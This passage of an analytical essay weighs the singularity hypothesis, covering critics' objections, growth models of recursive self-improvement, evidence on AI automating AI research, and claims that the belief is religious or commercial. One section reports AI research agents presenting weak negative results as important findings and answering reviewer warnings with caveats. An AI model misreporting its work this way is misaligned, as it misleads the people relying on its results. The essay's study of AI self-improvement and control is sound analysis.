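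A commenter on *Rebooting the singularity* raised a similar objection to the advocates' growth model. OpenAI had found that its systems needed exponential increases in computing power for linear gains in accuracy, so the commenter doubted that doubling the computing power would double the research. Davidson's co-author replied that copies of an AI researcher would work on different tasks in parallel instead of trying to do a single task more accurately. He compared this to a laboratory that could keep duplicating its best engineer, while other companies have to hire less and less talented people as they grow. The commenter answered that the copies would all share the same blind spots. If the commenter is right, a thousand copies would do less than a thousand times the research, and the growth model overestimates the speed of an explosion.

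Thorstad suggests in a footnote that one could define intelligence as the AI researcher François Chollet does, as the efficiency with which a system learns new skills, and measure it with Chollet's Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, a set of puzzles. The ARC Prize Foundation's *Claude Opus 5* (July 2026) reported that Anthropic's AI model of that name scored 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1, the original version of the test. This is strong evidence that present AI is capable, but it does not meet Thorstad's request for a measure with consistent exponential growth. Scores cannot exceed 100%, so they cannot show whether a system has become ten or a thousand times more intelligent.

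Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of the magazine *Wired*, rejects the idea of such a measure. In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (2017), he argues that intelligence consists of many different abilities, mixed differently in each kind of mind, and so is not a single scale with insects at the bottom, humans above them and superintelligence at the top. A squirrel can remember where it buried thousands of nuts, which most people could not do, but that does not place it above or below them. In his view, it makes no sense to call a machine "smarter than humans" in general.

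Advocates do not need a single scale of intelligence. A machine that was better than people at every ability they care about would be more capable however those abilities were weighted. Chalmers's alternative argument needs only one ability that helps a machine build successors with more of it. Recent AI progress has weakened Kelly's argument somewhat, because larger language models have tended to improve at many different tasks together. There would be no reason to expect this if abilities were completely separate. But the improvements have been uneven, so his warning against assuming that all abilities rise together still applies.

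### Can a machine improve its own intelligence?

Chalmers's main evidence that intelligence could keep amplifying itself was his comparison of Turing with an average person. Thorstad objects that this example comes from the very beginning of computing, when many easy discoveries remained. He also thinks Chalmers confuses intelligence with the ability to design machines. Some of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than he was but could not have designed a computer.

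Chalmers could drop intelligence and argue only about design ability, but Thorstad thinks the Turing example would still fail. It is not obvious that Turing's machines could design anything, so they do not show design ability passing from one generation to the next. It is also not obvious that the difference between Turing and an average person was small.

Walsh similarly distinguishes being good at a task from being able to get better at it, and he considers this one of his strongest arguments. A system might learn to prove theorems without learning anything about how to improve its own learning algorithm. People also find it much easier to learn a new skill than to get better at learning in general. Average performance on IQ tests has risen only slowly over the past century.

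Yampolskiy concedes that this is probably the strongest of Walsh's objections. He replies that a machine superior to people in every field would also be superior at AI research, so it would improve AI if that were possible. This follows from the definition of superintelligence, but he assumes the machine is already superintelligent, and the dispute is about how a machine would become superintelligent.

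In 2016 Walsh wrote, "The deep learning algorithms have not improved themselves." This part of his case has since weakened, because AI now helps to build better AI, as Clark said in his Bangkok lecture. Walsh's distinction still matters, because a system that helps engineers write code may not be able to discover a better way for machines to learn. But the question is now how much AI contributes to AI research.

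Walsh's other arguments concern where an explosion would start. He adapts Vinge's example and says that a dog that thinks faster is still unlikely to play chess. Yampolskiy thinks a dog might learn to play a decent game if it had thousands of years to train, and mentions people who lost large parts of their brains and still had nearly normal abilities. He admits that nobody will know without an experiment on an accurately simulated dog. Yampolskiy had already conceded the more important point, that giving a system more hardware does not make it better at improving itself, in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (2015), a paper with many of the same arguments as Walsh's.

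Walsh also asks why human intelligence should be the tipping point for runaway growth. He thinks it is circular to say that people are special because they can build intelligent machines, as this assumes they can build one that could start an explosion. Yampolskiy answers with the Church–Turing thesis, which implies that a person with unlimited time and paper could compute anything that any computer can. But so could a laptop with unlimited memory, and laptops do not redesign themselves. A better answer for advocates is that humans currently do AI research, so a machine at about the human level could take over the work.

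Self-improvement could also run into diminishing returns, as Chalmers acknowledged. In an example from Walsh, each improvement is half as large as the last, so the system never more than doubles its intelligence. The writer Ramez Naam reaches the same limit in *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears* by assuming that the difficulty of designing a mind increases with the square of its intelligence. An AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could then design a successor 40% more intelligent than itself. The next gain would be only 19%, and the series would level off at double the first AI's intelligence.

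Yampolskiy replies that shrinking gains can still add up to infinity, as in the series 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 and so on. He is right about the mathematics, but this series grows so slowly that its total takes 12,367 terms to exceed 10 and more than 10^43 terms to exceed 100. A machine that improved this way could improve without limit, but its intelligence would not explode unless each step also became enormously faster than the last.

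A better objection to Naam's calculation is that it assumes a designer can produce a successor of only a certain intelligence, however long the designer works. Human researchers have improved AI for decades without becoming noticeably more intelligent, because they build on earlier discoveries. If machines can do the same, Naam's limit does not hold, and the outcome again depends on whether research effort grows faster than the problems get harder.

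### Will machines reach the human level?

Some critics argue that machines will not reach the human level soon, or not by the present method. Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and his colleague Mark Greaves argued against Kurzweil's prediction of a singularity by 2045 in a 2011 article. According to AI Impacts' outline, *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near*, they pointed out that human-level AI requires software as well as fast hardware. To write the software, people would have to understand the brain in detail, find a way to duplicate brains, or create something equivalent from scratch.

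Allen and Greaves thought a detailed understanding of the brain was unlikely by 2045 because of what they called the "complexity brake". As scientists learn more about a natural system, they need more specialized knowledge and more complicated theories to make further progress. In a passage quoted in The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011), they wrote that the brain's neural structure was "getting harder" to understand as people learned more about it.

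Kurzweil (2011), in *Kurzweil responds*, complained that Allen did not seem to have read his book. He gave a more substantial answer to this kind of argument in *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*. There he estimated that the genome, which contains the brain's design, compresses to between 30 and 100 million bytes, and concluded that the design is about a billion times simpler than the brain. However, a short set of instructions can be very hard to understand, so we cannot infer from the genome's size how long it will take to work out how the brain thinks.

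In *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, Lincoln Cannon (2011) replied that a singularity does not require anyone to understand the brain, because people can scan and simulate systems they do not understand. Today's language models support his conclusion in a different way, because developers trained them on huge amounts of text without a detailed theory of the brain and without fully understanding the resulting models. This does not prove that machines will reach the human level, but it seriously weakens the claim that brain science has to come first. The complexity brake could still slow progress later, if the problems that more intelligent machines need to solve get harder faster than the machines improve.

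The deep learning pioneer Yann LeCun argues that language models will not reach human-level intelligence. In his view, a system that learns mainly from text misses much of what children and animals learn by seeing the world and acting in it. He wants researchers to build systems that learn how the world works, predict what will happen and plan using those predictions.

LeCun thinks human-level AI is possible, and Good's argument would apply to whichever method achieved it. If LeCun is right about language models, advocates who expect them to start the explosion will have to wait for another approach. Progress on tasks such as the ARC puzzles has weakened broad claims that these models only repeat what they have read. It is less evidence that they understand the physical world, where LeCun thinks they are weakest. But an explosion might not require machines to understand the physical world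 as well as a child does. Much of AI research is programming and mathematics, so a language model might automate it while remaining below the human level in other ways.

### Change without a break

Chaisson expects superintelligence but doubts that there will be a sudden break in history. Eden considers this view a powerful counterargument to the singularity hypothesis. But a step that is ordinary on a cosmic scale can be decisive for those who live through it. Eden quotes the researcher Anders Sandberg, who wrote that "a tiny increment" in problem-solving and group coordination was enough for humans to leave the other apes behind. Chaisson's argument is a judgement about what counts as important, so no amount of AI progress could refute it.

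Kelly made a different argument for gradual change in his essay *The Singularity Is Always Near*. An exponential curve has no point at which it suddenly becomes steep. Wherever people stand on it, the past looks flat and the near future looks almost vertical, so every generation can believe that the singularity is just ahead. In his response, Kurzweil agreed that the singularity is not a discrete event. However, a smooth curve does not rule out a break in history, which might come from what happens when the curve passes a certain level.

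One reader of *Summary* asked why an intelligence explosion would have to last more than a few days to count as a singularity. A defender of the paper replied that accelerating growth that soon stops would resemble world population growth between 1800 and 2000, which was impressive but hardly comparable to crossing a black hole's event horizon. The reader answered that the break would come when people were no longer the most intelligent beings and no longer controlled their own future. By that standard, even slow growth could eventually lead to a break.

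The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor develop the gradualist position in most detail in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society over decades. They do not mean that AI is unimportant or will stop improving. They treat progress in AI methods, the development of useful products, and adoption as separate processes. People and organisations have to change how they work before they benefit much from a new technology. Factory owners, for example, had to reorganise their buildings and production around electric motors before electricity made them much more productive. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly for similar reasons, especially where mistakes are dangerous.

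They also argue that what matters is power, meaning the ability to change the world, not intelligence by itself. People owe most of their power to technology and institutions, and can use AI to increase it. A more intelligent machine would therefore not automatically take control, particularly if people limited what it could do without their approval.

Advocates can reply that an intelligence explosion need not wait for the rest of the economy. The companies that build AI can use it in their own research as soon as it works, without persuading hospitals or factories to adopt it. In the growth model, slow adoption elsewhere makes no difference. AI-assisted research could produce superintelligence while most organisations were still learning to use earlier systems, although the whole world would not change at once. Narayanan and Kapoor have a stronger case if AI research itself depends on experience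 that accumulates slowly outside the laboratory, since better software would not remove that delay.

Rapid progress on AI tests does little to weaken their argument, because they expect AI's abilities to improve faster than people can put them to use. But they do make predictions that could fail. If AI took over most research within a few years, or quickly replaced people across much of the economy, it would be hard to keep calling it a normal technology.

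## What AI research itself shows so far

AI companies now use AI in much of their own research, so the argument about self-improvement no longer has to rely on evidence from chips, crops and chess ratings. The main factual question is whether AI speeds up AI research enough to make the process self-reinforcing. People who agree on the facts can still interpret them very differently. According to *When AI Builds AI*, a 2026 report from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, some observers see the early stages of Good's feedback loop, while others compare AI tools to the spreadsheets that replaced paper.

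### Why better AI is not enough evidence

AI can improve quickly even if it contributes little to its own improvement, because companies keep putting more into AI research. According to estimates collected in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), the computing power used to train AI systems has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, and the staff of leading AI companies roughly doubled or tripled each year from 2023 to 2025.

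To isolate AI's own contribution, Cunningham and colleagues look for what they call self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI alone can speed up progress without growth in staff or computing power. They reserve "intelligence explosion" for growth that would reach infinity in a finite time, while other researchers use the term for any AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of progress into months. If progress became ten times faster and then levelled off, it would be an explosion only by the looser definition.

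Greater use of AI in research does not prove much either. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that recursive improvement requires the gains from one cycle to increase the capacity for the next. An AI that redesigns a chatbot's menus does part of the company's work but does not make the next AI better at research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* similarly concedes that public benchmarks cannot show how much AI is speeding up AI development.

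Steady progress today doesn't prove that no explosion will come. The advocates' growth model describes what happens once AI does all the research. While people still do most of the difficult work, a better AI adds only a little to the research effort, so progress might accelerate very little until AI does nearly all of the work.

### Estimates of r

In that model, r is the number of times software doubles for each doubling of research effort, and progress accelerates only if r is above 1. Eth and Davidson compared the speed of software progress with the growth in the number of human researchers. Software had probably grown faster, which implies that r is above 1.

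Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill later produced central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 for three subfields of AI research. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 28 September 2026) uses these estimates as its main evidence on diminishing returns. Its authors include the deep learning pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic, as well as Eth and Davidson. They calculated that if r stayed in this range after full automation, and nothing else slowed progress, progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half.

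The difference between 1.2 and 1.9 matters more than it may seem. The growth model from the advocates' case gives the following results:

| r | Doublings before progress is ten times faster | Improvement in software by then |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 20 | about a millionfold |
| 1.5 | 10 | about a thousandfold |
| 1.9 | 7 | about 130-fold |

At r = 1.2, software would have to become a million times as capable on the same chips before progress was ten times faster, and it might well reach a physical limit first. The advocates' argument therefore requires r to stay well above 1.

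The estimates are rough. Nobody has a direct measure of past research effort, so researchers have used substitutes such as the number of published papers on language processing. Counting those papers leaves out the ideas that language researchers took from the rest of AI. The estimates' full range of uncertainty includes values below 1.

Estimates of software progress vary just as much. Cunningham and colleagues assumed that the efficiency of AI algorithms triples every year, so that reaching a given level of capability takes a third as much computing power as it did a year before. They also assumed that research effort triples every year, which makes r exactly 1. But one study they cite estimates tenfold progress a year across the whole development process, and another estimates 2.5-fold progress a year in the main stage of training the largest models. With the same growth in effort, the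 first figure would make r about 2.1 and the second about 0.8. Current data are therefore compatible with either an explosion or a process that fizzles out.

### Would computing power hold it back?

Researchers need chips to test their ideas. If AI supplied the equivalent of a million new researchers but no new chips, most of them might have to wait to run experiments. An intelligence explosion driven by software alone is possible only if careful thought can replace many of those experiments.

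Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how easily AI companies can substitute computing for researchers, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over that period, so a company that could easily make this substitution should have bought much more computing per researcher. The elasticity of substitution is the percentage by which computing per researcher rises when wages rise by 1% relative to the price of computing. If it is above 1, a growing AI workforce could keep making progress on the same chips. If it is below 1, the supply of chips eventually limits the progress that workforce can make.

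The first model gave an elasticity of 2.58, which favours the advocates. The second model assumed that useful experiments have to be nearly as large as the biggest AI systems at the time. Those systems grew so fast that each experiment became more expensive even as computing became cheaper. This model gave an elasticity of −0.10. Negative values are impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, at which extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

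The same data support opposite answers, depending on how large experiments need to be. If the second model is right, a software explosion would require each discovery to make later ones so much easier that human researchers could set off the explosion by themselves. Whitfill and Wu considered this fairly implausible.

Neither result deserves much confidence, because both rest on only 27 observations and on guesses for some of the most important numbers. One assumption was that every company used a third as much computing for research as for training, in every year. If the true ratio was different but constant, the results would not be affected, but if it changed over time, both could be distorted. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that experiments used about 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024, and final training runs only 10%. The two figures may be based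 on different definitions of research and training, but they are very far apart.

Chan and colleagues also call the evidence on computing mixed. Small experiments may reveal little about what works in the largest systems, but researchers can already extrapolate from some very small experiments, and AI might help them do so better. Advocates of the singularity hypothesis have to hope that these methods improve at least as fast as the systems grow.

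Computing power could also limit the use of new ideas after researchers have tested them. Hans Gundlach and colleagues found that past improvements in algorithms helped large systems more than small ones. To show where this could lead, Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme model in which

capability = min(A, T) × T,

where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is the computing power used for training. If T is 100, improving A from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000. Improving A from 100 to a million does nothing more until the company gets more chips. The real relationship is surely less abrupt, but AI researchers might still discover excellent algorithms that nobody has the hardware to exploit.

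Advocates can answer that revenue from better AI will pay for more chips. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) simulates this economic loop. In the simulation, full automation of software research, together with 5% automation in other sectors, led to a singularity within six years. This result supports the singularity hypothesis but not the prediction of an explosion within months on existing hardware, because chip factories take years to build. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) presents a newer model of when AI can replace human researchers, which deliberately leaves out shortages of computing power for training and experiments.

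### How much of the work AI does

Anthropic rates its research and development work on a six-level scale, from no AI involvement to full autonomy. According to its published figures, the share that its AI, Claude, "leads" rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. Chan and colleagues describe "leading" as completing work with only high-level human supervision. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a November report from Apollo Research, which studies the risks of advanced AI, states that Claude at least "collaborates" on more than 90% of the work, meaning that it does large parts of a task under close human direction.

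Anthropic acknowledged that it had used its own models to make the ratings. The models could overstate how much work AI leads, and outsiders cannot easily check the ratings. The more serious limitation is that the index measures the share of work that AI leads, not how fast research advances. AI might lead many tasks that were never holding research back, or tasks that people had skipped because they were not worth the time.

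Figures on code have the same weakness. Claude wrote over 80% of the code that Anthropic adopted by May 2026 and over 90% by November. Each engineer was adding about eight times as many lines a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but that does not mean eight times as many discoveries. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review of this code had become the bottleneck.

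Pistillo and colleagues report that Claude's sessions at Anthropic spend around 80% of their time waiting for human input. Thorstad's argument about slow steps predicts such a bottleneck, but without the waiting, the sessions could finish in about a fifth of the time. A critic can say that people still slow the process, and an advocate can answer that companies have a strong incentive to remove them from it.

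OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run AI on internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. In November, according to the company, its research organisation used 5.7 workdays of AI effort for every human workday. OpenAI probably would not use AI this much if it were useless, but these figures measure the resources going into its research, not the results.

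The closest evidence to a measurement of the speed of AI progress comes from METR, which tests the abilities of AI systems. Pistillo and colleagues cite its finding that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks around twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, and that Anthropic's internal use of AI was likely contributing. This is evidence for the advocates, but it does not establish self-sustaining acceleration, because extra chips and staff may have caused part of the increase, and progress can double in speed once without doubling again. Anthropic has announced that it may soon meet its own definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI", which implies that it had not yet done so.

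### Can AI do the research itself?

Most tests of AI research ability measure how well a system can improve a score, such as the speed of training a small model. But much real research consists of deciding what to measure and noticing when an idea has failed. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested AI agents on this kind of work, using two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made public.

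They gave each paper's central question to an agent, an AI system that can carry out long tasks without supervision. The agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. It had six days, $3,000 of model usage, and additional computing power for experiments. It could not look up the answer because the original paper was not on the web. Each paper's authors then reviewed the agent's work as they would a conference submission.

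The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6 overall. The agents proposed sensible directions, much like those in the original studies. They then tested their hypotheses on small datasets that they had picked by hand or made up, and presented weak negative results as important findings. Both agents abandoned their most ambitious goals within ten hours, never fundamentally changed course, and finished with less than half of their budget spent. AI reviewers warned them about many of the faults that the human reviewers later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats.

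These failures suggest that the full automation assumed in the growth model had not arrived by the middle of 2026. But the study is small, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Kapoor and Narayanan, who wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, both worked on the study, and the result suits their view. However, the team repeated one of the tests with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and saw nearly all the same failures. They also released the reviews, though not the detailed logs for the still unpublished paper.

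AI has done better in other tests. When Anthropic compared its models with human researchers at making research decisions, Claude Mythos Preview did better than the humans 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for models from 2025. Making one good decision is easier than running a project for a week, but the improvement is in the kind of judgement that the agents lacked.

Chan and colleagues also mention an AI-written paper that passed peer review at a workshop of a major conference. Kirgis and colleagues caution against reading much into this, because the developers had submitted three papers and only one passed, and because conference reviewing is erratic. When NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, the results implied that about half of the accepted papers would have failed a second review.

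### How close the feedback loop is to sustaining itself

Cunningham and colleagues used the available figures to estimate the strength of the whole feedback loop. Better algorithms make AI more capable, more capable AI makes researchers more productive, and more productive researchers find better algorithms. The loop sustains itself if

r × research gain per point of capability × points of capability per unit of algorithmic progress > 1.

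The measure of capability is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many AI tests into one scale. Judging from past data, doubling the efficiency of the algorithms raises a system's score by about 4.5 points. If r is 1, research productivity also has to double over those 4.5 points, or rise by roughly 15% per point.

Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive, and an influential experiment found that it made them less productive. Anthropic's staff have since estimated in a survey that Claude makes them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, well below the threshold, which would have required a roughly tenfold gain.

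The researchers believe even fourfold is very likely an overestimate. In a METR survey, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which by the same arithmetic would be only 2% to 4% a point. Engineering is also only part of research, so a company whose engineers work four times as fast does not make discoveries four times as fast.

These numbers are the best available reason to think that an intelligence explosion had not begun by September 2026, but they don't rule out one starting soon. A recent increase may not show up in an average over 16 points, and Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point has been rising. The threshold also depends on r. If the estimate of 1.9 applies here, the threshold falls to about 8%, which Anthropic's self-reported gain would already exceed, though the smaller gains in METR's survey would not. Chan and colleagues also conclude that productivity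 gains have not reached the threshold but that newer systems are probably getting closer to it.

### An acceleration that stays narrow

Even if the loop sustained itself, AI might get better mainly at improving AI. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help find better algorithms, from broad ones, which matter to the rest of the economy. Only the narrow ones have to keep growing for the loop to continue. AI could then progress very rapidly in programming and mathematics but slowly elsewhere, which would fall short of superintelligence.

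The loop could also stop after what they call a growth spurt. AI might improve only some of the steps in training, and the others would slow the whole process, as in Thorstad's argument. Some improvements also have an obvious limit. Software that already uses a chip at 50% of its capacity can become at most twice as efficient.

The need for data could also keep an acceleration narrow. In programming and mathematics, a system can make many attempts and learn from the ones that a computer confirms are correct. Chan and colleagues note that progress in fields such as biology may depend on slower and more expensive feedback from the real world. Reed (2026) goes further in *The Goodhart Singularity: Automating R&D is not sufficient for superintelligence*, arguing that a system can become good at solving problems only if it has a source of them, and that the only such source is slow and difficult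 contact with the world. On this view, automated research inside a data centre would not quickly produce a general superintelligence.

Narayanan and Kapoor's case needs a reason why AI research itself has to wait for experience from outside the laboratory, and Reed's argument, if correct, would supply one. But Reed assumes that future systems will need about as much experience as present ones. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a narrow system might discover algorithms that learn from far fewer examples, and narrow progress could then quickly become broad. No experiment has yet shown which outcome is more likely.

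### What would count as evidence

The best evidence for the advocates would be progress that keeps accelerating after researchers subtract the effects of extra staff and chips. For example, critics would struggle to explain it if algorithmic efficiency tripled in one year, then rose tenfold in the next and a hundredfold in the year after, while the company grew no faster than before. Advocates would find it equally hard to explain why progress continued at its old rate if AI came to lead nearly all of the research.

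A slowdown in the supply of chips would also help show whether AI progress depends mainly on software or on computing power. Shortages of electricity or money may cause one, and local opposition has already stopped some data centres in the United States. An intelligence explosion driven by software should continue regardless. If progress slowed along with the supply, that would suggest it had depended mostly on computing power. Anthropic considers a stall in the present trend unlikely because its curves have not started to flatten, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*. This is weak evidence, since an S-shaped curve looks exponential until it starts to bend.

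Companies could settle some questions by randomly assigning research teams different amounts of labour and computing, then seeing which made more difference. The labour could come from AI, which would be cheaper than hiring people. If additional AI researchers made good progress without additional chips, the strongest objection to a software explosion would be much weaker. If they mostly repeated one another's work or waited for experiments, the growth model would be too optimistic. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat their test with more papers and newer models. If agents regularly produced publishable answers, this would show that AI can do more than the engineering, while continued failure would suggest that Anthropic's index overstates how close research is to full automation.

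A reliable value of r would help both sides, but only the companies have the figures to calculate it. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish how much computing they use to train new models and how they divide their research spending among staff, experiments and running AI systems that do research. They found almost no public data on spending in the last category. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring companies to report this breakdown.

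## How critics describe advocates

The evidence leaves room for disagreement about an intelligence explosion, and many critics have tried to explain why advocates believe in one anyway. They say that the belief is a substitute for religion, that it makes money for the people who spread it, or that it belongs to an objectionable political programme. Any of these explanations could be correct and the hypothesis still be true. Advocates' motives matter only to someone whose sole evidence for the hypothesis is the advocates' word.

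### Faith without evidence

One version of the religious charge concerns the evidence. In *Belief in The Singularity is Fideistic*, Bringsjord and Bringsjord (2011) distinguished three views about when a person may believe in something momentous and unseen, such as the arrival of the singularity within a century. Rationalists require a deductive proof or argument, and empiricists require direct observation. Fideists think people ought to believe without evidence, or even against it. The Bringsjords held that the arguments for a singularity fail and that observation counts against it, so they concluded that people who believe in it must be fideists. They doubted that anyone in science or engineering should take fideists seriously.

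The Bringsjords' main observation no longer holds. In 2011 they wrote that "a sharp toddler of today makes a mockery of" any machine that tried to converse, but language models now converse fluently on almost any subject. This removes the fact they had counted against an intelligence explosion, though it does not show that one is coming.

In the version they published with Paul Bello in the book *Singularity Hypotheses*, they conclude that believers are fideists whether or not the singularity ever happens. Like Thorstad's arguments, the charge therefore concerns whether anyone has given a good reason to accept the hypothesis.

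The chapter disputes Chalmers's first premise, that people will create human-level AI. If human minds can compute things no ordinary computer can, and if AI and the process of building it are limited to what ordinary computers can do, then AI could never reach the human level. The chapter argues that the premise is not certain because these suppositions are consistent, but Chalmers never claimed certainty. Showing that the premise is improbable would require evidence that minds have this extra power. Michael Anissimov, who defended the advocates in the same book, replied that decades of cognitive science suggest they don't.

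Chalmers answered Selmer Bringsjord's related argument that ordinary computers could never build machines of a more powerful computational class. He pointed out that intelligence does not depend on the class. If human minds are no more powerful than ordinary computers, then mice, apes and Einstein all belong to the same class, and a machine in that class could be far more intelligent than Einstein.

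Vinge objected to the standard of evidence. He wrote that pure deduction is of little use outside mathematics, and that people can rarely test claims about future inventions by experiment, so they have to consider several scenarios and watch for signs of each. He did not mind if some entrepreneurs had faith, because without it there would be fewer failures but also fewer inventions.

Vinge is right about the strictest form of the test, since a forecast of sea level in 2100 also concerns something momentous and unseen, and nobody can deduce it from premises that are certain. The Bringsjords' framework has more lenient forms, one of which asks only for an "evident" argument. Using that form means deciding whether arguments like Chalmers's are good enough, and calling people fideists doesn't help with that. Kelly's suggestion that belief in a superhuman AI takeover is closer to religion than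 to science doesn't help either, because it depends on his claim that there is no evidence for the assumptions behind the belief.

### The resemblance to prophecy

Other critics compare advocates' beliefs to religious ones. The phrase "rapture of the nerds" likens the singularity to the moment when some evangelical Christians believe God will lift the faithful up to heaven. The novelist Cory Doctorow, however, could not tell whether the singularity was "a technical belief system or a spiritual one", as he wrote in the introduction to his interview with Kurzweil, *When the Singularity is More Than a Literary Device*.

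The scholar of religion Robert Geraci has studied in detail how predictions about AI resemble apocalyptic religion. Ancient Jewish and Christian writers expected God to end history, create a new world and raise the dead in glorious new bodies. Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec expected people to upload their minds into machines and live on in a transformed world, with evolution rather than God guaranteeing the result. Geraci and Robinson describe these claims as borrowing their structure from texts such as the Book of Revelation. In *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI*, Geraci goes further and attributes the beliefs to "pervasive Judaeo-Christian apocalyptic beliefs", noting that different approaches are common in Japan.

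If Geraci is right, he has explained why the idea appeals to Americans more than whether it is true. A culture full of stories about the end of the world will produce many false prophecies, but people will also use its language to describe real dangers. Singler observes that some of these communities deride religion yet return to its stories. This may embarrass them, but it is not a mistake in their reasoning about machines.

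The philosopher Diane Proudfoot, who also wrote a chapter for *Singularity Hypotheses*, focused on the hope of living forever as software. She explained this hope using terror management theory, a psychological account of how people defend themselves against the fear of death. She acknowledged that this explanation does not falsify the singularity hypothesis, any more than it falsifies the claims of supernatural religion.

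Proudfoot also questioned whether anyone could survive as software. A backup of a person's mind might be exactly like the original without being the same person. And if each of several backups would be a mere copy, so would a single backup. Francis Heylighen, who studies complex systems, found the religious parallels convincing but dismissed distinctions like these as "analytic nitpicking". The distinctions do matter to whether people could survive being uploaded, as advocates have promised. However, they don't affect the argument for an intelligence explosion, because machines could go on designing better machines even if nobody survived uploading.

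The singularity hypothesis least resembles religion in its most distinctive idea, Good's mechanism, in which intelligent beings create more intelligent ones in turn. Chalmers remarked that very few of the theological forerunners another philosopher had collected include this idea. Immortality and a new world, however, are old religious ideas. Some sympathisers do not mind the comparison with religion. Cannon (2011), in *Technological Singularity as Religious Ideology*, agreed with another writer that the singularity is not itself a religion but is compatible with religious views.

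### AI prophecy and climate warnings

An undergraduate studying philosophy and religion argued in an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum that climate change deserves more attention than AI. Many of the forum's readers consider AI the greater danger. The essay criticized Ord, who had put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next century at about 10% from AI and 0.1% from climate change. To support its argument, the essay compared three groups who predict disaster and concluded that AI researchers resemble evangelical Christians more than they resemble climate scientists.

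Part of the argument is about track records. According to an assessment the essay cites, all 17 climate models published between 1970 and 2000 correctly projected warming, and 10 of them closely matched the observed rate. AI researchers had fallen short of their own hopes by 1973, and Japan put $850 million into a much-advertised project that ended in 1992 "with a whimper". These records are relevant because people who have often been wrong about the future of their field deserve less trust when they predict it again, whether or not their predictions resemble the Book of Revelation.

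The rest of the argument is that AI predictions are less credible because of their content. They involve a sudden break in history, virtual heavens and the remaking of the world by a single being, whereas climate scientists describe a gradual process with known causes. A commenter who had worked on climate for almost ten years objected that climate change has apocalyptic followers too, and that scholars have compared parts of environmentalism to religious sects. The commenter added that in both fields many intermediate predictions had come true but the predicted apocalypse had not, so it was a mistake to discount only the AI predictions. The essay's author disagreed, pointing to melting glaciers and worse fires and hurricanes.

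Other commenters questioned the track record. One listed AI successes that had come sooner than forecasters expected, including the 2016 victory over the Go champion Lee Sedol, and the author conceded that these made the risk somewhat more credible. Another asked whether the scientist who first proposed the greenhouse effect in 1824, long before temperatures had measurably risen, was closer to a prophet.

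He was not, because he had a physical theory that other people could test. The commenters were right that having apocalyptic followers does not discredit a claim, since it would also discredit climate science. Climate scientists deserve more confidence because they have tested their models against decades of observations, while advocates of the singularity hypothesis still lack a reliable value of r for their models. This difference does not depend on whether the advocates are religious or want to live forever.

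### Money and power

The science journalist John Horgan once treated the singularity as a joke. In a 2008 conference debate with Kurzweil, he told the audience that he had once become a godlike cosmic computer on drugs and had not enjoyed it. He stopped treating it as a joke after ChatGPT appeared and technology billionaires allied themselves with President Trump. In *The Singularity Cult*, Horgan (2025) praised *More Everything Forever*, a book by the astrophysicist Adam Becker that questions whether superintelligence, immortality and space colonies are feasible or desirable. He credited Becker with helping him see the "cult" as a product of capitalism. Horgan thinks men like Altman want money and power, as the robber barons did, and also want to live long enough to enjoy them.

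Horgan made one argument about the hypothesis itself. He said there had been no breakthroughs against cancer or mental illness since 2008, and that nobody understands how brains produce minds. This is a fair objection to the view that all technology accelerates together, but a poor one to an explosion in AI software, which doesn't depend on progress in medicine.

The commercial charge also appears in DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from the research institute founded by the computer scientist Timnit Gebru. It mocks executives who promise utopia "for the measly price of SEVEN TRILLION DOLLARS", a figure it attributes to Altman. Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf worry about how such wealth affects research. They argue, in a passage quoted in Hendrix's *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (2024), that a small group of industrialists appears to limit what people can say in mainstream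 computer science publications.

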